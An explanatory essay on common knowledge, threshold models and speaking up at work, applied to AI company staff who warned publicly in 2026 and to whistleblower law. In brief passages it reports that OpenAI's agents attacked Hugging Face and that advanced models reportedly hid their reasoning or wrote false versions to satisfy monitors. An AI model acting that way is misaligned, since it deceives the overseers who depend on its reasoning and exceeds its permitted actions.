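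Later work supports the result. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, the 2026 paper on how people sense that something is public, cites four papers that found that people were much more likely to coordinate after a public announcement than after messages that gave them only a few layers of knowledge about what others knew. But Pinker is an author of all four, so they are not independent replications.

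The three researchers also point out a gap in this research. A public signal might prompt people to act together without thinking about anybody's beliefs, just as corals all release their eggs and sperm at the full moon. The researchers therefore asked people directly what the characters in short stories would believe. In one story, two neighbours are talking in their garden when a car crashes in front of them. Participants were on average 88% certain that one neighbour was thinking about the crash. They were 76% certain of a belief with two layers ("Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash") and still 73% certain of one with six.

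In a second study, 57 people considered a scenario in which two security guards saw a student spill coffee in a library. When the guards were standing in the open, 89.5% of participants agreed that one guard would be justified in holding a belief with 18 layers, too many for anyone to follow in their head. When each guard saw the spill without knowing the other was there, only 17.5% agreed.

Strictly, nobody should have agreed in the second case. Participants were also about a third certain that these hidden guards had beliefs about each other, though nothing in the video justified this. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, and the third caught it. Ruth, who reads the shift log alone, may likewise come to feel that the night gap is openly known when none of her colleagues knows that she has noticed it.

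How plainly someone speaks also matters. The paper describes earlier research in which people credited two speakers with more layers of knowledge (each knows that the other knows, and so on) when one of them blurted something out than when he strongly hinted at it. An engineer who only hints at a problem, by joking over lunch that the test system must sleep well, may leave the others unsure whether everyone understood.

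### When more than two people have to act

Most of these experiments involved pairs. Joint action is harder in a larger group, especially if it needs every member, because a single doubter can then block it. Suppose the eight engineers write a letter that will work only if all of them sign it, and Ruth thinks each of the other seven is 90% likely to sign. The chance that all seven do is 0.9^7, or about 48%. If five signatures are enough, Ruth needs only four of the other seven, and the chance rises above 99%.

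People can also decide at different times. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined a crowd in which each person joins a riot after seeing a certain number of others join, which he called the person's threshold. One reason people wait for others is that the risk to each person falls as the crowd grows. Granovetter also applied the idea to strikes, expecting teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it.

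His example also applies to a staff of 100 deciding whether to criticise their company openly. One employee has a threshold of 0 and will speak even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first employee speaks, which is enough for the second, and the two of them are enough for the third, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

Suppose someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the employee whose threshold is 1. The first employee still speaks, but nobody is willing to speak second, so the other 99 stay silent.

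In general, let r(t) be the share of the staff who have spoken by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. The table applies this to several versions of the staff.

| Thresholds | Average threshold | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 | 49.50 | 100 |
| The same, but the person with threshold 1 now needs 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
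| The same as the first row, but the person with threshold 40 now needs 41 | 49.51 | 40 |
| Everyone has a threshold of 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The staff in the last row are by far the most willing to speak, but they all keep quiet because nobody will go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) use this case in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* to show that a group with a strong interest in acting can do less than one with a weak interest.

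The average threshold doesn't predict what a single statement will do. A survey of employees' willingness to speak would give almost identical results for the first two staffs, but one statement leads to 99 more in the first and none in the second. The result depends on whether anyone is willing to speak after just one colleague has. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A manager who sees one critic and 99 silent colleagues may decide that the critic is a crank, even though the staff are almost identical to one in which everybody would have spoken.

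The value of a second statement is just as hard to judge. Suppose that, in the second row, somebody with a high threshold loses patience and repeats what the first critic said. Two people have now spoken, so the two with a threshold of 2 speak next, and then everyone else does. The repeated statement leads 98 more people to speak, even though it contains no new information.

People can only respond to statements they know about. If the first critic emails the manager privately, the email doesn't meet anyone's threshold, even if it is more persuasive than a public remark. Granovetter recognised that it matters who can see whom. An employee who needs to see two critics before speaking up will stay silent if one of the two works in an office she never hears from.

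Real people don't follow a rule this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko ran computer simulations in which people sometimes spoke too early or kept quiet although enough others had spoken. In groups of 100 with thresholds spread around an average of 25, about a quarter of the groups ended with nearly everybody taking part when everyone followed their threshold exactly, and the rest failed. With an average error rate of about 3%, all the groups reached full participation within 25 rounds, because somebody eventually acted early and brought the number taking part up to the next person's threshold.

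Errors helped much less in groups of ten, where the result still varied widely between groups. Ruth's team of eight is about that size, so the effect of one statement would depend heavily on who was in the team. In a company of thousands, the general level of concern would be a better guide. This conclusion comes from simulations in which people could join in by mistake and then withdraw without penalty. An employee who speaks too early can't take it back, and may have left the company before anyone else speaks up.

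### What Saudi men believed about other men

Someone may have a high threshold because she thinks her colleagues disagree with her. If they privately agree, telling her so should make her more willing to act. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this in Saudi Arabia, where men seldom discussed their opinions on whether women should be allowed to work outside the home.

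The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and held sessions of 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurately guessing how many others in their session had agreed. About three-quarters guessed too low, which is an example of pluralistic ignorance.

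The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service for women. About 32% of the men who had heard the number chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. The whole increase came from men who had guessed too low, which suggests that correcting their guesses caused it.

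Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again. In the uncorrected group, 6% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1% said they had been to an interview. Among men who had heard the true number, the figures were 16% and 6%. The study was too small to show whether more of the wives had found work.

In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either by phone from home or in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Of the women told this, 33% chose the malls and 26% turned up to do the job, compared with 18% and 15% of the others.

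Some men may have changed their own opinion when they heard what their neighbours thought, but most already supported women's work, and the effect was no smaller among those men. Another survey suggested that the mistake had lasted because the subject wasn't discussed enough. Men who often talked about it with friends and relatives had a fairly accurate idea of what others thought, while those who rarely did were badly wrong.

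This is good evidence that correcting a false belief about other people's views can change behaviour outside a laboratory. It doesn't test common knowledge, because only half the men heard the true number. A man who heard it learned what his neighbours thought, but he couldn't assume that they had learned the same about him. Apparently, correcting a person's own belief is enough to change some decisions, even without common knowledge.

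Ruth's company could similarly tell the engineers the results of a confidential questionnaire about the night gap. If seven of the eight rated it as dangerous and each had guessed that only two would, some might speak up. The results would do little for an engineer who fears the manager rather than her colleagues' opinion. Ruth would also still need the manager to change the rota, whereas the Saudi men could act on their own once they had the number. And if only two of the eight were worried, sharing the results might discourage both from speaking up.

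### Hearing a colleague speak

Employees usually learn that a colleague is willing to speak up by hearing them do it. In *You Speak, I Speak*, Ng, Lucianetti and colleagues studied whether hearing a colleague speak up makes employees readier to do so themselves. They asked 661 people to imagine attending a product meeting with a co-worker called Bryan, who either made suggestions or said nothing. People who read that Bryan spoke were more confident in their own ability to speak up (4.21 compared with 3.88 on a five-point scale) and more convinced that doing so would be useful to them (4.12 compared with 3.81). The more strongly people held either belief, the more inclined they were to speak.

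The main result did not depend on whether the researchers described Bryan as a friend or an acquaintance, or as competent or incompetent. A second experiment, in which 548 people recalled a real meeting, gave similar results, though with a much smaller change in how useful they thought speaking would be.

The researchers then surveyed 549 pairs of colleagues in Hong Kong and Italy. In each pair, one employee reported how often their colleague made suggestions and what they themselves believed about speaking up, and the colleague rated how often that employee spoke up. Employees who saw their colleague speak up more often spoke up slightly more themselves. The effect through the two beliefs together was about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which few managers would notice. People who work together may also speak up for a shared reason, such as a project that invites comment, although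 the researchers tried to allow for how welcome suggestions were.

Lin and colleagues found that observers often feel inspired by a colleague who speaks up. They also found that observers who see work as zero-sum, so that one person's gain is another's loss, were more likely to feel distressed, and that distressed observers behaved worse towards other people. Ruth's report could encourage one colleague and make another resent her.

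All this evidence concerns suggestions for improving work. Ng and colleagues did not study criticism of the company or test what happens when an employee sees a manager reject a colleague's idea. Bryan's listeners had no reason to think he had been ignored or punished. This matters for safety because an engineer who watched the manager dismiss Ruth's warning might learn that speaking up is pointless.

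### When one report is enough and when it is not

Public knowledge made people more willing to act in some experiments and less willing in others. In the earlier bystander experiments, only one merchant needed to help, and merchants in the larger groups helped less after a loudspeaker announcement. The butcher and the baker needed each other's cooperation, and a loudspeaker announcement made them more willing to take the risk.

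The difference comes from what a colleague's action does to the value of one's own. Suppose that Ruth and Tom both know about the night gap, that a fix is worth b to Ruth, and that speaking costs her c. She thinks Tom will speak with probability p. If the manager will act on a single report, as in a volunteer's dilemma, Ruth's gain from speaking instead of waiting is

b(1 − p) − c.

If the manager will act only when both of them complain, her gain is

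bp − c.

Suppose c is a fifth of b. If one report is enough, Ruth should speak if she thinks Tom is less than 80% likely to. If both must complain, she should speak if she thinks he is more than 20% likely to. A remark over lunch that raises her estimate from 10% to 90% would therefore change her decision from speaking to waiting in the first case, and from waiting to speaking in the second.

So when one report would solve the problem, each person can have less reason to make it if many others also know, and the remedy is to make one person responsible. When many people have to act together, they need to know that the others know and are ready to act, and a public statement can give them that knowledge. Making one person responsible would help much less, because one person can't solve the problem alone.

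The same concern can change from one kind to the other. A single report about the night gap may be enough if the manager hasn't noticed it. If she has noticed and refuses to pay for a night shift, the engineers may have to go to the board together. They can also misjudge which situation they face. Ruth might spend a month collecting support for a request that the manager would have granted right away, or go alone to a manager who gives way only when the team asks together.

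### Careers, opponents and tired listeners

Participants in the coordination experiments risked little if they guessed wrong, but an employee who criticises an AI company in public, as some did in September 2026, may be risking their career. In the formulas, a larger c narrows the range of beliefs at which Ruth should speak in either case. If the harm to her from speaking is nine-tenths as large as the benefit of the fix, she should join Tom only if she is more than 90% sure that he will speak. Few announcements could make her that confident, so a public statement may have no effect in an office even if it works well in a laboratory.

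The butcher and baker had no opponent either, whereas an employer hears the same statement as the staff and can respond before they do. In the staff of 100, a manager who wanted silence would only have to promote or dismiss the one employee with a threshold of 1. But if the dismissal made the others angry, their thresholds might fall and more of them might speak. Granovetter's model takes everyone's threshold as given, so we can't use it to predict which would happen.

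These experiments also did not measure how repetition affects an audience. If the muddy children's father repeated his announcement, nothing would change, because the children already had common knowledge. In an office, repeating a statement may help, because people forget and newcomers never heard it the first time. It may also teach listeners to stop paying attention. Thomas's merchants had good reason to listen to the loudspeaker, because they heard it when there was money to be made. A manager who hears about the night gap every Monday may stop taking in what the engineers tell her, and so miss the news that the gap has widened.

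## AI company staff who said publicly what colleagues said privately

Until 2024, OpenAI's agreements required departing employees to stay silent and allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had removed these clauses in May of that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Under the old terms, an employee leaving with $1 million in options risked losing the whole sum by giving a public warning.

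On 4 June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and for freedom to go public until one existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and that it had to keep its technology from hostile countries. It later published its policy on raising concerns, and staff began to criticise the company more openly. On 11 September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The Straits Times'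 *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes the post in its report on his dismissal less than three weeks later.

After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, had coined the word "pacing" for slowing development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up.

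### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that can improve itself.

The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports more of what Coxon wrote. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone within the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but kept going because they expected somebody less careful to get there first. He hoped American companies would agree to slow down, and thought a temporary ban on making models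 more capable might be necessary.

Coxon disclosed what his colleagues believed, not a hidden fault. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he expected the pressure of the race to make companies cut corners (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)). Some of what his colleagues believed was already public, since Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, had put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Coxon's newer claim was that company leaders softened their language in public.

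Coxon's former colleagues learned little from his posts. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. "It's just public-facing now." A New York Times report reprinted by The Irish Times quotes this message and another from an employee who was glad that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". People in the chat already knew that the others were worried, so pluralistic ignorance can't explain why they hadn't said so publicly. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had been scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. Leahy has an interest in the matter, but Milliken and colleagues' interviewees also described a fear of being labelled negatively.

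Speaking out also cost Coxon his Anthropic equity. He left after four months, two months before any of it would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of talking up the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI.

The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the posts had more than 115 million views by the next day and 169 million by 13 September. Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Views count how often a post appeared on a screen, so fewer people must have read them.

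Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument explains the difference, because more senior people had made it before. But the audience had changed. Polls showed that Americans had turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% thought it was a bad idea to build them quickly. Lichtenberg also describes cascades, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it or because so many others seem to accept it. Cascades can spread true or false warnings, so Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

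### Whether the posts caused what followed

Within three months, AI executives, members of Congress and OpenAI had all done things Coxon might have wanted. Most of these actions had another possible cause that predated his posts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Rival cause |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 September | Staff at three AI companies voiced fears under their own names | The July breach |
| 9 to 10 September | Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" | The breach, data centres and the coming midterm elections |
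| The same week | Altman told staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals | OpenAI had already paused some training |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress, and Altman promised to let in outside evaluators | The breach and the July letter |
| 16 November | OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors | A White House accord, and pressure over the breach |

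The effect on other staff is the easiest to trace. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also at Anthropic, backed Coxon's account, and Wang, at OpenAI, posted in response to it. By the end of the week, at least eight current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had spoken up under their own names.

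Coxon seems to have changed how bluntly people spoke more than how many spoke, although the pattern looks like Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person speaks once enough others have. Eight people is a small number compared with the 1,100 who had already signed the July letter. That letter asked for tools to control the pace of development, while Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote on 11 September that he was worried AI "will kill us all".

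Employees at AI companies were already worried before Coxon left. Nine people told The New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had met after the July breach to discuss what to do, and that many agreed the companies were building AI too quickly. Coxon said the breach had added to his fears too. If he had stayed, these employees would still have been worried, but they might have discussed it only at private dinners and in encrypted chats.

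Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a 3,800-word essay calling on companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He links to the July letter, but Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that he never names Coxon. He did respond to Coxon elsewhere, and paddo quotes him as agreeing with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

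The timing suggests that the posts had some influence. If the breach alone would have led Amodei to publish the essay within the following six months, with every week equally likely, the chance of it appearing in the week after Coxon resigned would be 1 in 26, or about 4%. But the weeks were probably not equally likely, because METR's investigation of the breach came out on 26 August and Amodei relies on it in the essay. The same news could have prompted both men to act at about the same time. Coxon may have led Amodei to publish sooner, but there is little sign that he changed what Amodei proposed.

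There is less reason to credit him with prompting Altman's remarks to staff. OpenAI had already paused some training over safety concerns, and Altman had told US officials that AI development needed pacing, according to Mint. Some other apparent responses had probably been in preparation for longer. For example, the account Anthropic published on 10 September of how criminals and other attackers misused its models was the third such report since March 2025.

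Politicians responded faster than they had to earlier resignations. Cruz, a Republican, commented within about 48 hours, and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna called the outpouring from AI workers a wake-up call. They also had the November midterms to consider, in which worries about electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By early October, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a bill to pause the development of advanced AI, and Khanna wanted at least a temporary ban on AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, both rejected a slowdown.

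### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

The promise of outside evaluators is a better test than the speeches, because a company can say it favours caution without changing what it does. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would have desks, badges and company computers, could talk directly to staff, and would publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not delete findings for being unfavourable. Altman replied that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

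On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
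| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These agreements go well beyond what OpenAI had allowed before. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site, while Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI has withheld something and how that weakens Apollo's conclusions.

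They still fall short of Altman's pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the projects are short, that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Amodei had listed that check first among an embedded evaluator's tasks. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored an alert, Apollo might have to leave that out of its report.

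Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI gets to approve many of the people who will assess it. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI over copyright. But METR, which has more reason to stay on good terms with the company, had written in October that evaluators should ideally have about the same access as an employee studying similar questions.

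OpenAI presented the agreements as partly fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary pledge that it and five other companies had signed in September, and did not mention Altman's promise. California sued OpenAI the same week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had said in early October that it was finalising the agreements, so the lawsuit can't have started the process. Coxon's posts might have contributed indirectly, by prompting Amodei to make a commitment that Altman then felt he had to match.

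Publicity contributed less to other changes in conduct. OpenAI's own tests could have led it to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra even if no one had resigned from Anthropic.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and had written publicly about the dangers of AI in the previous weeks. On 10 September Balesni had posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

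The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different and unconvincing reason. Balesni says a caller told him the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work, and says she couldn't get IT to remove that access afterwards. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, sets out all three accounts.

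OpenAI says its investigation found repeated violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers described in an open letter. It has not said publicly what the breach was. In its statement of 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI's research leaders also wrote that they had valued the three researchers' willingness to challenge ideas.

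OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face breach, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI had looked for a leak after an article in September about the design of the Astra model, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted chat service. The three say they broke no rules and, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026), that they were not the source of the article.

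The leak inquiry gives OpenAI a plausible motive unrelated to their public posts. Other employees had also criticised the industry that month, including Julie Steele, an OpenAI safety researcher who said AI companies needed to slow down, and none of the published accounts mentions action against her. But a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. Ruling this out would require knowing how OpenAI has treated employees who shared similar information but had never embarrassed it. Its internal records might show this, but it has not published them.

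Colleagues can become more careful without being sure that OpenAI was retaliating. Suppose an employee has $2 million in equity still to vest and used to think that talking to an outside researcher carried a 1% risk of dismissal. If she now thinks the risk is 5%, her expected loss from the conversation has risen from $20,000 to $100,000. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", and all three wrote that the dismissals were having a chilling effect. They have friends at OpenAI who may have told them this, but they are also parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. A chilling effect would be a particular problem for Apollo, whose work depends partly on what employees are willing to tell it.

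### The case for more pressure

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wants far more people to hold AI companies to account. He would like staff to object loudly and sometimes resign in public, and journalists and experts to explain what the companies are doing wrong. He argues that such pressure has achieved a lot for modest effort, because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the "bad guys". He also thinks governments will often be too slow to step in.

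His best example is a draft law that Anthropic had privately shown to people in Washington. It would have let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and any order would have expired after 45 days. It would also have stopped states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. After fierce criticism online, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the part about the states. Wiblin thinks the promised changes do not go far enough. Still, this is clearer evidence that public pressure works than anything that followed Coxon's resignation, because the critics attacked particular clauses and Anthropic then agreed to change some of them.

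In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, but it supports Wiblin's view that AI companies care what potential staff think of them.

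### The case against

Public warnings can reveal information that should stay secret. OpenAI made this argument in 2024, and it is strongest for details that would help somebody build or steal a dangerous model. Coxon avoided the problem by describing people's beliefs, but this gave outsiders almost nothing they could check. An engineer may need test results she has promised to keep confidential to persuade a sceptical regulator, and without them she may have only her opinion to offer.

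The opinions of people who have seen unreleased models can still be informative. But eight employees who each give a 10% chance of extinction may not have made eight independent estimates, because they read the same papers, know the same incidents and talk in the same group chats. A member of the public who has heard Hubinger's figure therefore learns less from Balesni's, and repeated warnings without new evidence may leave people bored or more frightened than the facts justify.

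Some AI workers were already tired of open letters and safety group chats. Two people told The New York Times that colleagues joked about having lost count of how many they had signed or joined. The July letter had more than a thousand signatures, but Coxon drew much more attention on his own. Another letter with the same request would probably add little unless its signatories promised to act, for example by refusing to work on a particular training run.

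Employees who resign can no longer refuse to do work they think is unsafe. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a risky training run. If 20 of them leave in protest, the share who would object falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of 80). Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, raised this problem two days after Coxon's resignation, when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The coalition aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and Mishkin encouraged people who kept their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Coxon gave up little leverage, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, it lost an employee who had helped outsiders investigate its worst known incident.

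Public alarm may also strengthen the companies it is aimed at. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Amodei may have been sincere, but staff who want tighter control of AI companies may find that their warnings lend authority to a plan written by one of those companies.

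### Unreleased models

Employees were still talking to journalists in late November, but now anonymously. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep the models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

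The sources gave the public more information than Coxon had. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Researchers rely on this written reasoning to catch a model that is breaking rules, so a regulator could ask to see the test records. But readers can't tell how many of the two dozen sources had seen the behaviour themselves, or whether several were repeating the same story. After the dismissals at OpenAI, though, the sources had good reason to stay anonymous.

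Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety and no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and that a model could be dangerous even if the company never released it.

In his second essay, published six days later, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and proposed that the law require them at every leading AI company. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replied on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly because both had intellectual property to protect. Amodei also wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.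 He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but some of the people who had spoken to Mills thought it was already time to stop.

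## Laws on reporting what the recipient already knows

Many of the AI employees who spoke out in 2026 repeated things their managers already knew. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court unanimously ruled that whistleblower law can protect an employee from punishment even if she told nobody anything new. The case concerned unpaid wages at a nightclub.

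### A complaint about three shifts

In April 2014 a bartender told the owner of Kolla's, a nightclub in Orange County, that he had not paid her for her last three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. California's Labor Commissioner sued under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which bars employers from retaliating against an employee for "disclosing information" about a suspected violation of the law.

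The trial court ruled against the Commissioner on this point because the bartender had complained to her employer and not to a government agency. The Court of Appeal found that this ruling relied on an outdated version of section 1102.5. Lawmakers had extended the section in 2013 to cover complaints inside a company. The court still rejected the claim because it held that disclosing meant revealing "something new, or at least believed by the discloser to be new", and the owner must have known that he had not paid her.

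The California Supreme Court disagreed, partly because people often have to disclose things that the other person can already see. Anyone selling a house in California, for example, must disclose whether it has an oven, a patio or a gazebo. Section 1102.5 also covers reports to an employee with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" a violation, and a manager can correct a violation she has known about for years. The judges thought the wrongdoer might even be the person best placed to correct it.

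They also objected that, under the Court of Appeal's definition, an employee who knew that a colleague had already reported a violation would lose her protection if she reported it too. They called this a "first known report" rule. Under it, Ruth could lose protection for her own report by first asking the other seven engineers whether anyone had told the manager, as Messinger advises people to do.

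The judges expected the rule to discourage employees from backing up a colleague. Investigators would miss corroborating evidence, and an employer could more easily ignore a complaint from one person. The volunteer's dilemma gives a rough idea of the effect. If losing legal protection doubled the downside of speaking, from a fifth of the value of a fix to two-fifths, the chance that all eight engineers stay silent would rise from 16% to 35%. But few employees know how a court defines "disclose", so the effect would probably be smaller, except on those who consult a lawyer first.

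Kolla's took no part in the case, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue the other side. He warned that a broad definition could turn everyday workplace disputes into whistleblower cases. The judges replied that an employee must still have reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of the law, which rules out mere disagreements about policy. But this requirement also excludes many safety warnings. If no law requires anyone to watch a test system at night, section 1102.5 does not protect Ruth's complaint about the rota, whether or not her manager knew about the gap.

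### What counts as already known

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most US federal employees, but the appeals court that hears their cases interpreted "disclosure" narrowly. In 1995 it held that the Act did not cover complaints made to the alleged wrongdoers. In 2000 it excluded information that was already public, and in 2001 it ruled that telling a wrongdoer about his own misconduct was not a disclosure. Congress overrode these rulings with the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. A federal employee's disclosure now counts even if she makes it to a supervisor who took part in the wrongdoing, or if somebody else has already disclosed the same information.

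In Britain, section 43L(3) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 defines disclosure to include bringing information to the attention of someone who already knows it. A manager therefore gains nothing by proving that she knew about a danger before an employee raised it. She might harm her own case by admitting that she knew and had not fixed it.

The articles of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, contain no exception for information that managers already have. But one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, states that protection should not extend to people who report information "already fully available in the public domain". A recital can guide a court but is not binding. The word "fully" also leaves room to protect reports that add to what is public. For example, if a newspaper has written that a company tests its models overnight,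 an engineer who reports that nobody watches those tests is adding new information.

The US False Claims Act has the strictest requirement of the four. It lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep a share of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%. A court must dismiss the suit if the news media or certain federal proceedings or reports have already made substantially the same allegations public, unless the government objects or the person is an "original source". A person can qualify as an original source by having told the government before the allegations became public, or by having independent knowledge that "materially adds" to them and giving it to the government before suing.

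### Why rewards depend on new information

The government pays rewards to get information, so it makes sense to ask whether it needed that information. Suppose a company repays $10 million and the person who sued receives 20%. If she supplied evidence that officials lacked, the government has paid her $2 million and kept $8 million that it might never have recovered otherwise. But if she copied her allegations from a newspaper that officials had also read, it has paid $2 million for information it already had.

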